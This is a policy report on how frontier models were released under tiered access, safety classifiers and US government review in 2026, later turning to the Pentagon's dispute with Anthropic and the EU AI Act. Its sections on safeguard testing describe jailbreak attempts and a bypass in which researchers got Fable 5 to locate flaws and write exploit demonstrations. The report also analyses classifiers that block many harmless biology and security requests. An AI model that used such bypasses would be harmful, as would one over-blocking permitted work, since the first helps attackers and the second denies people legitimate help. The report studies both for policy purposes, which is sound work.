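On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both. A US ban on access by foreign nationals soon interrupted the public release for over two weeks because Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

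A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. At launch, it judged its own safeguards robust enough. The two statements are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic had said safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but at launch it accepted imprecise classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests.

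The classifiers covered three areas:

- Cybersecurity: finding and exploiting software flaws, and other tasks involved in an attack.
- Biology and chemistry: most requests on these subjects, because Anthropic no longer trusted its older, narrower block on questions about bioweapons.
- Distillation: attempts to collect the model's answers in bulk and train a competing model on them.

When a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. This is less restrictive than a refusal because a user who asks about an enzyme still gets a good answer, though not the best one available.

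Anthropic reported that the fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most of the affected sessions probably belonged to honest users, because attackers are so rare. If one session in 1,000 is malicious and the classifiers catch all of the malicious ones, a 5% fallback rate would affect 50,000 of every million sessions, and 49,000 of those would not be malicious. The average also doesn't show whether the fallback affects some groups much more than others. If biologists account for one session in 50, the service could switch models in every one of their sessions and add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

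Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' platforms. It said the data would help it detect new attacks and attacks spread over many requests, and find false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags). It promised to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

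For biology, Anthropic planned a separate programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers but keep the cybersecurity safeguards. Vaccine researchers and security teams each need only the capabilities relevant to their own work. *Asymmetry by Design* had suggested research into this kind of separation. It limits the damage if someone gets in under false pretences, because they gain only the dangerous capabilities that one programme allows.

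### What tests of the safeguards found

Anthropic reported several results for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The most relevant ones are about "universal" jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a safeguard for many different requests.

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Attack tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Fable made no progress |
| Harmful single requests, tested by an outside partner | Fable complied with none, including when the partner used publicly known jailbreaks |
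| Public reward scheme, more than 1,000 hours of testing | No universal jailbreak |
| Outside testing organisations, on long tasks | No universal jailbreak so far |
| UK AI Security Institute, brief initial test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The first result shows only that the classifiers recognise an attacker who makes no effort to hide. The last is the most informative, because a skilled team made progress quickly. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which is one reason it wants the logs. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that neither the company's own tests nor those of outside organisations had found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

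These results concern the public version. They are almost no help in judging the risk from approved users of Mythos, who do not need to get around a safeguard that Anthropic has lifted for them. Protection against misuse by these users depends on the vetting, the logs and the security of the accounts, and Anthropic has published much less about how well those work. The most useful missing figure is the share of dishonest applicants who are approved.

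### Narrowing the blocks

Anthropic started with broad blocks and narrowed them as its classifiers improved. In August it changed the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts for comments. Staff then produced new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

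After the change, people could ask Fable to interpret a laboratory result or explain a symptom with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% therefore reflects a large gain for patients, students and doctors, but a much smaller one for researchers, whom the restrictions had affected most.

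The figure also covers only one of the two errors a classifier can make. A classifier that never flagged anything would cut fallbacks by 100% but miss every harmful request. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests the old and new versions each missed, which the word "generally" does not quantify.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of the reduction came from better detection and some from a more permissive rule, which let users look for flaws in software but still barred them from developing exploits (working methods of attacking through a flaw). A provider should report the two effects separately, because a more permissive rule also gives attackers more help.

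### Results without direct access

Vetting everyone who could benefit from Mythos would take a long time, so Anthropic also looked for ways to share the model's results without giving people the model itself. In August it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

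In Claude Security, a customer chooses code for Mythos to scan. The customer receives a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested repair, which a person must approve. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on similar terms. A hospital that buys one of these products could benefit from Mythos without applying for anything.

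The weak point is that a list of flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but anyone who could scan another company's code would learn from the report where to attack. The provider therefore has to check ownership, even though it does not vet each user for the upper tier.

### Three tiers for security work

Anthropic had run its Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing since April, at first with a single level of access and without Mythos. On 6 October it introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) describes this as a merger of the two programmes. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the tiers exist because the public models block most cybersecurity work, while defenders need the strongest tools.

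The table sets out the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this by imitating real attackers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, building attack tools and exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
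| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also evidence of a genuine testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what the Red Team tier does not allow |
| Security | Multi-factor sign-in, access keys replaced every seven days | Sign-in that resists phishing, company devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
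| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand was causing delays | None, as the US government takes part in each review |

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards stay on.

To prove its eligibility for Red Team Access, a testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from real work. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. These rules make it hard to fake a firm, but they also exclude honest, skilled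 testers who work alone or started a company six months ago.

The security controls are easier to fake, because applicants attest to them. A dishonest firm can declare that it carries out background checks. Anthropic enforces some of the other conditions through its software. On its developer platform, the upper tiers don't work while access keys are turned on. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it removes some users.

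Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients usually see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. This strictness is sensible because a single approved firm could otherwise give thousands of unvetted people access to the tier.

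Rejected applicants can still use the public models and can apply again after seven days. That is fair to someone who sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest applicants more chances. If a fraudulent application has a 2% chance of success each time, someone who applies every week for a year has about a 65% chance of getting in. The real figure should be lower unless the applicant uses a new identity every time, because Anthropic can compare each application with earlier ones.

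Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs to act quickly because an attacker can do a lot of damage during a committee review. But an approved firm may have built its work around the model, and a mistaken withdrawal could leave its clients unprotected. A better rule would allow immediate suspension but give the firm the same written reasons and deadline that a rejected applicant should get.

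### Access for biologists

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Fable 5.1. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development, while the safeguards in other fields stay in place. When Fable 5.1 was released, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, for biology or cybersecurity, though Anthropic was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

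By 9 November the two programmes had become the normal route to the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats the June arrangement. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In seven months, Anthropic had gone from offering the restricted-access model to about 50 chosen partners to letting even individual security researchers apply for it.

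Relaxing restrictions for vetted users is harder in biology than in security. A security firm can show that it owns a system or has written permission to attack it, and an outsider can verify this, but biologists have no equivalent proof for working on a disease. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. A biology programme therefore has to rely more on the institution, its laboratory safety rules and its publications.

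OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted users fewer restrictions. It is open to selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Researchers at small institutes without such an agreement still face this friction.

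### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI made a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. According to AppSec Santa, it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic launched the first version of its verification programme. A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was trained mainly to be more permissive and was not much more capable.

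OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests. When asked to demonstrate a flaw that was already public, the ordinary version declined, while the version for verified defenders produced a working demonstration. When asked to try the attack on a live website, only GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. The two upper levels therefore differ in whether the model will carry out an attack on a real system or only help study it in isolation. That is a useful boundary, but the model cannot verify that the user has permission to test the website, so the provider depends on having chosen its users well.

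The programme is now called Daybreak and has a Blue tier and a Red tier. OpenAI describes Blue as being for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Red as giving specialised models to organisations that carry out authorised attacks. Users need further approval for the strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the tiers | Mainly the permitted work, with the same models in each | The permitted work and the model |
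| Newest general models in the lower tier | Fewer restrictions | Standard safeguards |
| Individuals | Lower tier only | Lower tier only |
| How access turns on | Mostly by workspace or staff role | By workspace or project, then for each request |
| Serving clients | Separate approval for each service | Not under Daybreak, but through a partner programme |

The second row matters most to people who work alone. An independent researcher in Anthropic's lower tier can use its strongest model with fewer restrictions. Under Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is more cautious with each new model and relaxes its restrictions later. Anthropic relies more heavily on its own checks, since a fraudster who passes the easiest of them can use Mythos, though only for defensive tasks.

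OpenAI's per-request switch for reducing refusals is a good idea that other providers could copy. It is off by default, so an engineer who asks an ordinary question, or an intruder who doesn't know about the setting, gets the normal safeguards. OpenAI also requires individual users to register a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. The cost of a key will deter few professionals, but anyone who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account.

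Neither company sells access purely as a product. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. But Axios described selective access as a way to control the most capable models "while still commercializing them". The companies could publish approval rates by applicant size to ease the suspicion that they favour large customers.

### The cost to researchers and to privacy

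Anthropic blocks so much biology mainly because the possible harm is so large, which can justify a very broad block. Suppose that falling back to a weaker model costs an honest user £10 in lost time, and that a full answer to a malicious user would do £10 million of harm on average. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than about one request in a million is malicious.

The same calculation supports the August change. An explanation of a cholesterol test cannot be used to do £10 million of harm, and when the harm is close to zero, blocking is not worthwhile however many users are malicious. The hard cases are requests such as designing a protein, where both the harm and the cost to an honest user may be far higher than in the example. Checking the user makes the most difference in these cases, because a classifier that sees only the request has little evidence of whether the user is malicious.

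Whether the early blocks were reasonable depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Anthropic says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. Blocked biologists lost very little compared with that delay, because they could still use Opus, but they were at a considerable disadvantage to competitors who had been admitted to the biology programme. Slow admissions are therefore a larger problem than the blocks themselves. Anthropic can shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers, which is faster than building a better classifier.

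The loss of privacy extends beyond approved users. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. That is a fair summary for approved users, but the 30-day rule of June also covered Fable, so ordinary business customers were monitored without getting fewer filters. When another company holds a copy of a law firm's or hospital's confidential material, an intruder could steal that copy too.

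Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the 30 days match a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and concludes that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". The match is weak evidence, since the order concerns models and not customers' conversations. But courts and agencies can ask for any data a company keeps, and a customer with foreign clients may have to explain that to those clients.

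Anthropic's case for data retention is strongest against attackers who split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, because a system that deletes each request after answering it cannot connect them. Thirty-day retention is a compromise, though, and a patient attacker could spread the work over three months.

The company soon softened the rule. With Fable 5.1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. The new safeguards protect privacy well and still work when one employee misuses the model, because the employer can investigate, but they work badly when the customer itself is doing harm.

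Access is riskiest when it combines few safeguards with few records. Under the October terms, an organisation already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption when it uses the Cyber Verification Program, though only for work on its own systems. It could then develop exploits with Mythos while Anthropic keeps no copy of the requests. A provider that allows this should limit it to the customers it has checked most thoroughly, and require them to keep their own logs and hand over the relevant parts after an incident.

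## Governments as gatekeepers and customers

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their newest models. The US government then set up a process for reviewing these models, and within a month it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back from the public. A government may know more than a company about foreign hackers, and it can consider the safety of people who aren't customers of any AI company. But it can also act on weak evidence or favour certain firms, and secret rules make either fault hard to detect. Governments are also large customers. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its model.

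### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Benchmark: the agencies develop a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computer systems, and set a threshold.
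2. Designation: the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Government access: a developer can give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to anyone else.
4. Trusted partners: the developer and the government together select organisations that get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

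The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no date for the public release that comes later. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to everyone.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The access period also applies only when a developer plans a release, so it would not have covered the research model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

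Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the review periods and partner lists could still "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The disclaimer is also limited because the order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

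The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary process will miss models if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Both concerns can be right, because a large company that sells to the government will find it hard to refuse, while a foreign developer that publishes its weights can ignore the process.

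### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first interventions came before the agencies had finished designing the process.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off worldwide |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
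| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

The directive of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit group Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. A provider should therefore work out before a launch which groups of users it could cut off separately.

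The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But the government's letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the government did not publish the letter.

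Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The marginal risk of this bypass was therefore close to zero. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes his view that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive.

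This evidence is strong on what the researchers got out of Fable but does not settle what a more determined attacker could have got. Without its safeguards, the same underlying model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. An official who learned that the safeguards had a hole could reasonably want to know how large it was before leaving the model online. Still, the government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch. It could have asked Anthropic to block the technique within days and kept a shutdown as a fallback.

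Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that this directive met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law on technologies essential to national security and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. Three opinions it published from 2009 to 2014 held that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown accepts that the public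 record supports a risk from foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a rule that covered every foreign person regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved organisations operate and defend US critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy notes that the government published neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them. This order makes sense if the government trusted its knowledge of the users more than it trusted the safeguards on the public version.

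For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security work. If other models could already do what the classifier now prevents, the change inconvenienced programmers while doing little to hinder attackers. But it did get Fable back online, which mattered far more to most programmers than the extra interruptions.

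Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with an order issued four weeks earlier that disclaimed preclearance. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

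The dispute showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a bypass on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn into an attack.
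- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. The scale would be most useful if governments and companies agreed in advance which scores justify a new classifier and which justify a shutdown. The provider should not do the scoring alone, because it loses money whenever the score is high.

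### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release on 26 June to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the ..." (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the government went further and approved each of the roughly 20 partners, and called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

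In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That kept it below the company's highest risk threshold. OpenAI said one reason for a phased release was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

The government's worry began in the spring. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming officials but accepted that the warning had some truth to it. A government that has heard this from the developer has a fair reason to look at the next model of similar strength.

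OpenAI complied with the request but did not want the restriction to become the long-term default, since it kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. The restriction lasted 13 days, and Quartz (2026) reported that the public release on 9 July followed the administration's approval.

Fable was offline for about 19 days. The timing matters more than the difference in length, because the directive removed a tool that some customers had already built into their work, while Sol's restrictions delayed one that most had never used. Officials who have doubts about a model should raise them before launch, and the order's 30-day period at least makes that possible.

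### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework is unclassified, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

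There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who may become a trusted partner, how long reviews last or whether a company can appeal. Protect Democracy asked only for these rules, which are unclassified.

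The lack of published rules left companies unsure how to join the partner programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership was highly sought after in corporate America in September and that this uncertainty was widespread. The order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with access to such models where appropriate, but these organisations are the least likely to have a lobbyist who can find out whom to ask.

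Critics also say secrecy favours the largest developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows what the reviewers want can plan its tests, safeguards and launch dates to suit, while one that doesn't may learn of a problem only when its model is ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, made this argument in a letter to the president on 9 September. They accepted that the government could withhold parts of the framework for national security.

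Early knowledge of the rules could plausibly help large firms with close contacts in Washington against smaller rivals, but nobody has measured this advantage. It may not protect them from the government, whose two known interventions affected Anthropic and OpenAI, both large firms with such contacts.

Protect Democracy requested documents about the US government's AI evaluation framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government then released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

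The public may also be learning less from the government's own testers. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its test findings. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the center, now called CAISSI, to report to it informally. Closer contact could speed up decisions, but it also makes it easier for officials who want a particular answer to pressure the testers.

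### Published criteria and outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the order's basic design. Under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The first change would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

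The second repair is to publish criteria for trusted partners. NIST would write them after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and would base them on what an organisation does. One might be "operates a water system that serves more than 50,000 people". A utility could check whether it qualifies, and a journalist could check whether the government had applied the criterion fairly.

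The criteria would be easy to write and would directly address the suspicion of favouritism. The case for the assessors is less clear. The centres are independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which would appoint them, already holds contracts with them and includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors but might be slow to challenge a decision their main client had already made. Adding a university or a foreign institute would help, though the classified benchmark makes that difficult. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which matters when the government has only 30 days.

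### Approval, blocking and the position in December 2026

In early December 2026 the review process was still voluntary and no federal law required approval for a new model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would change this. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

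- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create this power to block models but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

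Requiring companies to get approval before release differs most from letting a regulator block releases when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies release 30 advanced models in a year and the regulator can examine ten. The other 20 have to wait if every model needs approval, but are released unexamined if the regulator can only block. Approval is safer for models that could do irreversible harm, but the threshold for requiring it must be high enough to keep the queue short, and each decision needs a deadline.

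Either kind of law could improve on the events of June if it required the regulator to give reasons and let the company appeal quickly. The government would also have less need to stretch export rules that Congress wrote for other purposes. The bills would do little about open-weight models from abroad, which people could still download.

The UK's role in the Fable launch is an example of a milder approach. Its AI Security Institute tested the safeguards beforehand and made some progress in getting around them. Anthropic published that result in the system card and released the model. The testers gave advice that customers and other governments could read, but the company made the decision. This approach avoids most of the delay and favouritism, but it depends on the company cooperating and being willing to act on bad news. It would be too weak if the developer had strong commercial reasons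 to ignore the testers.

### The government as customer

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which deals with the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the government to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems must be reliable and controllable, and must comply with law, government policy and guidance. These requirements do not include compliance with a provider's terms of use, and a dispute over such terms was already in the courts.

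Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

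The United States normally applies a supply chain risk label to companies from countries it regards as adversaries, to exclude suppliers that might sabotage their products. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that a department that disliked the company's terms could simply stop buying from it. Besides ending a contract, the label damaged Anthropic's reputation and affected its dealings with other military contractors.

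The supply chain risk label was narrower than it first appeared, at least by the government's account in a California court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the judge that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

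### Two courts, two answers

There are two cases because the Pentagon used two different laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it challenged the designation made under a defence procurement statute in California, and the one made under a 2018 law about federal supply chains in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She noted that the department kept pursuing work with the company after applying the label, and wrote that "none of that is consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

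On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised under its contract. The Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, even though it had lost in California. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

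Under both rulings, a provider can still offer a government a contract with limits, and the government can still refuse it. The judges were deciding what the Pentagon could do after the two sides failed to agree. The Washington ruling nevertheless makes it riskier to insist on limits, since a supplier's refusal to drop them can become part of the evidence that it is a security risk.

### Whether a provider may bind a state

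The government's argument is partly about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). Voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful order, but neither the public nor the army chose Anthropic's executives. There is also a practical argument. Suppose a ship's defences have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a person can approve the shot. The crew needs to know beforehand that the software will work, and can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide whether the shot counts as autonomous warfare. If each of four suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, a single mission might have to satisfy all four lists.

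The simplest argument for the provider is that a seller may decline to supply a product for a use it considers dangerous. The provider may also know better than the buyer that its model makes too many mistakes to choose targets. And an "any lawful use" clause offers less protection than it seems to, because the law may not yet address what AI makes easy. An agency might buy location records from a data broker and ask a model to trace everyone who attended a protest. If the agency's lawyers considered that legal, the "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon prefers would allow it, while a ban on mass surveillance would not.

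A provider should be free to refuse, and a government should be free to buy elsewhere, which it can do without punishing the provider. The Pentagon has a stronger case on interference after the sale, because the provider of a hosted model can change it or close the account during an operation. The military could remove most of that risk by running a fixed copy on its own computers and testing each version before installing it, but the provider could then no longer see whether the military kept to the agreed limits.

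A contract could deal with both problems. It should define the forbidden uses precisely, for example by requiring a person to approve each strike on a human target, instead of banning "autonomous warfare", which the parties could later interpret differently. The provider would promise not to alter or withdraw the model without notice, perhaps the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed itself for removing Claude. An inspector with a security clearance, approved by both sides, could check the logs that the provider is not allowed to see.

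## Setting conditions for sensitive uses

Vetting and safety classifiers are meant to stop users who might want to cause harm. They are far less useful when an honest user makes a decision about somebody else. For example, a legitimate employer's request that a chatbot rank 200 job applications does not look dangerous, but a wrong ranking can harm applicants who may never learn that the employer used AI. Conditions for health, hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing therefore need to cover how far the system may influence a decision, who checks the decision, and how the affected person can find out that AI was used and object.

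### How the EU sorts uses

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to the use of a system. A provider can work out its position by answering four questions in order:

1. Does the Act prohibit the practice?
2. Is the system a safety part of a regulated product, or does its use appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses?
3. If the use is on the list, does an exception for narrow tasks apply?
4. Does the system talk to people or generate content? If so, transparency duties apply, whether or not it is high-risk.

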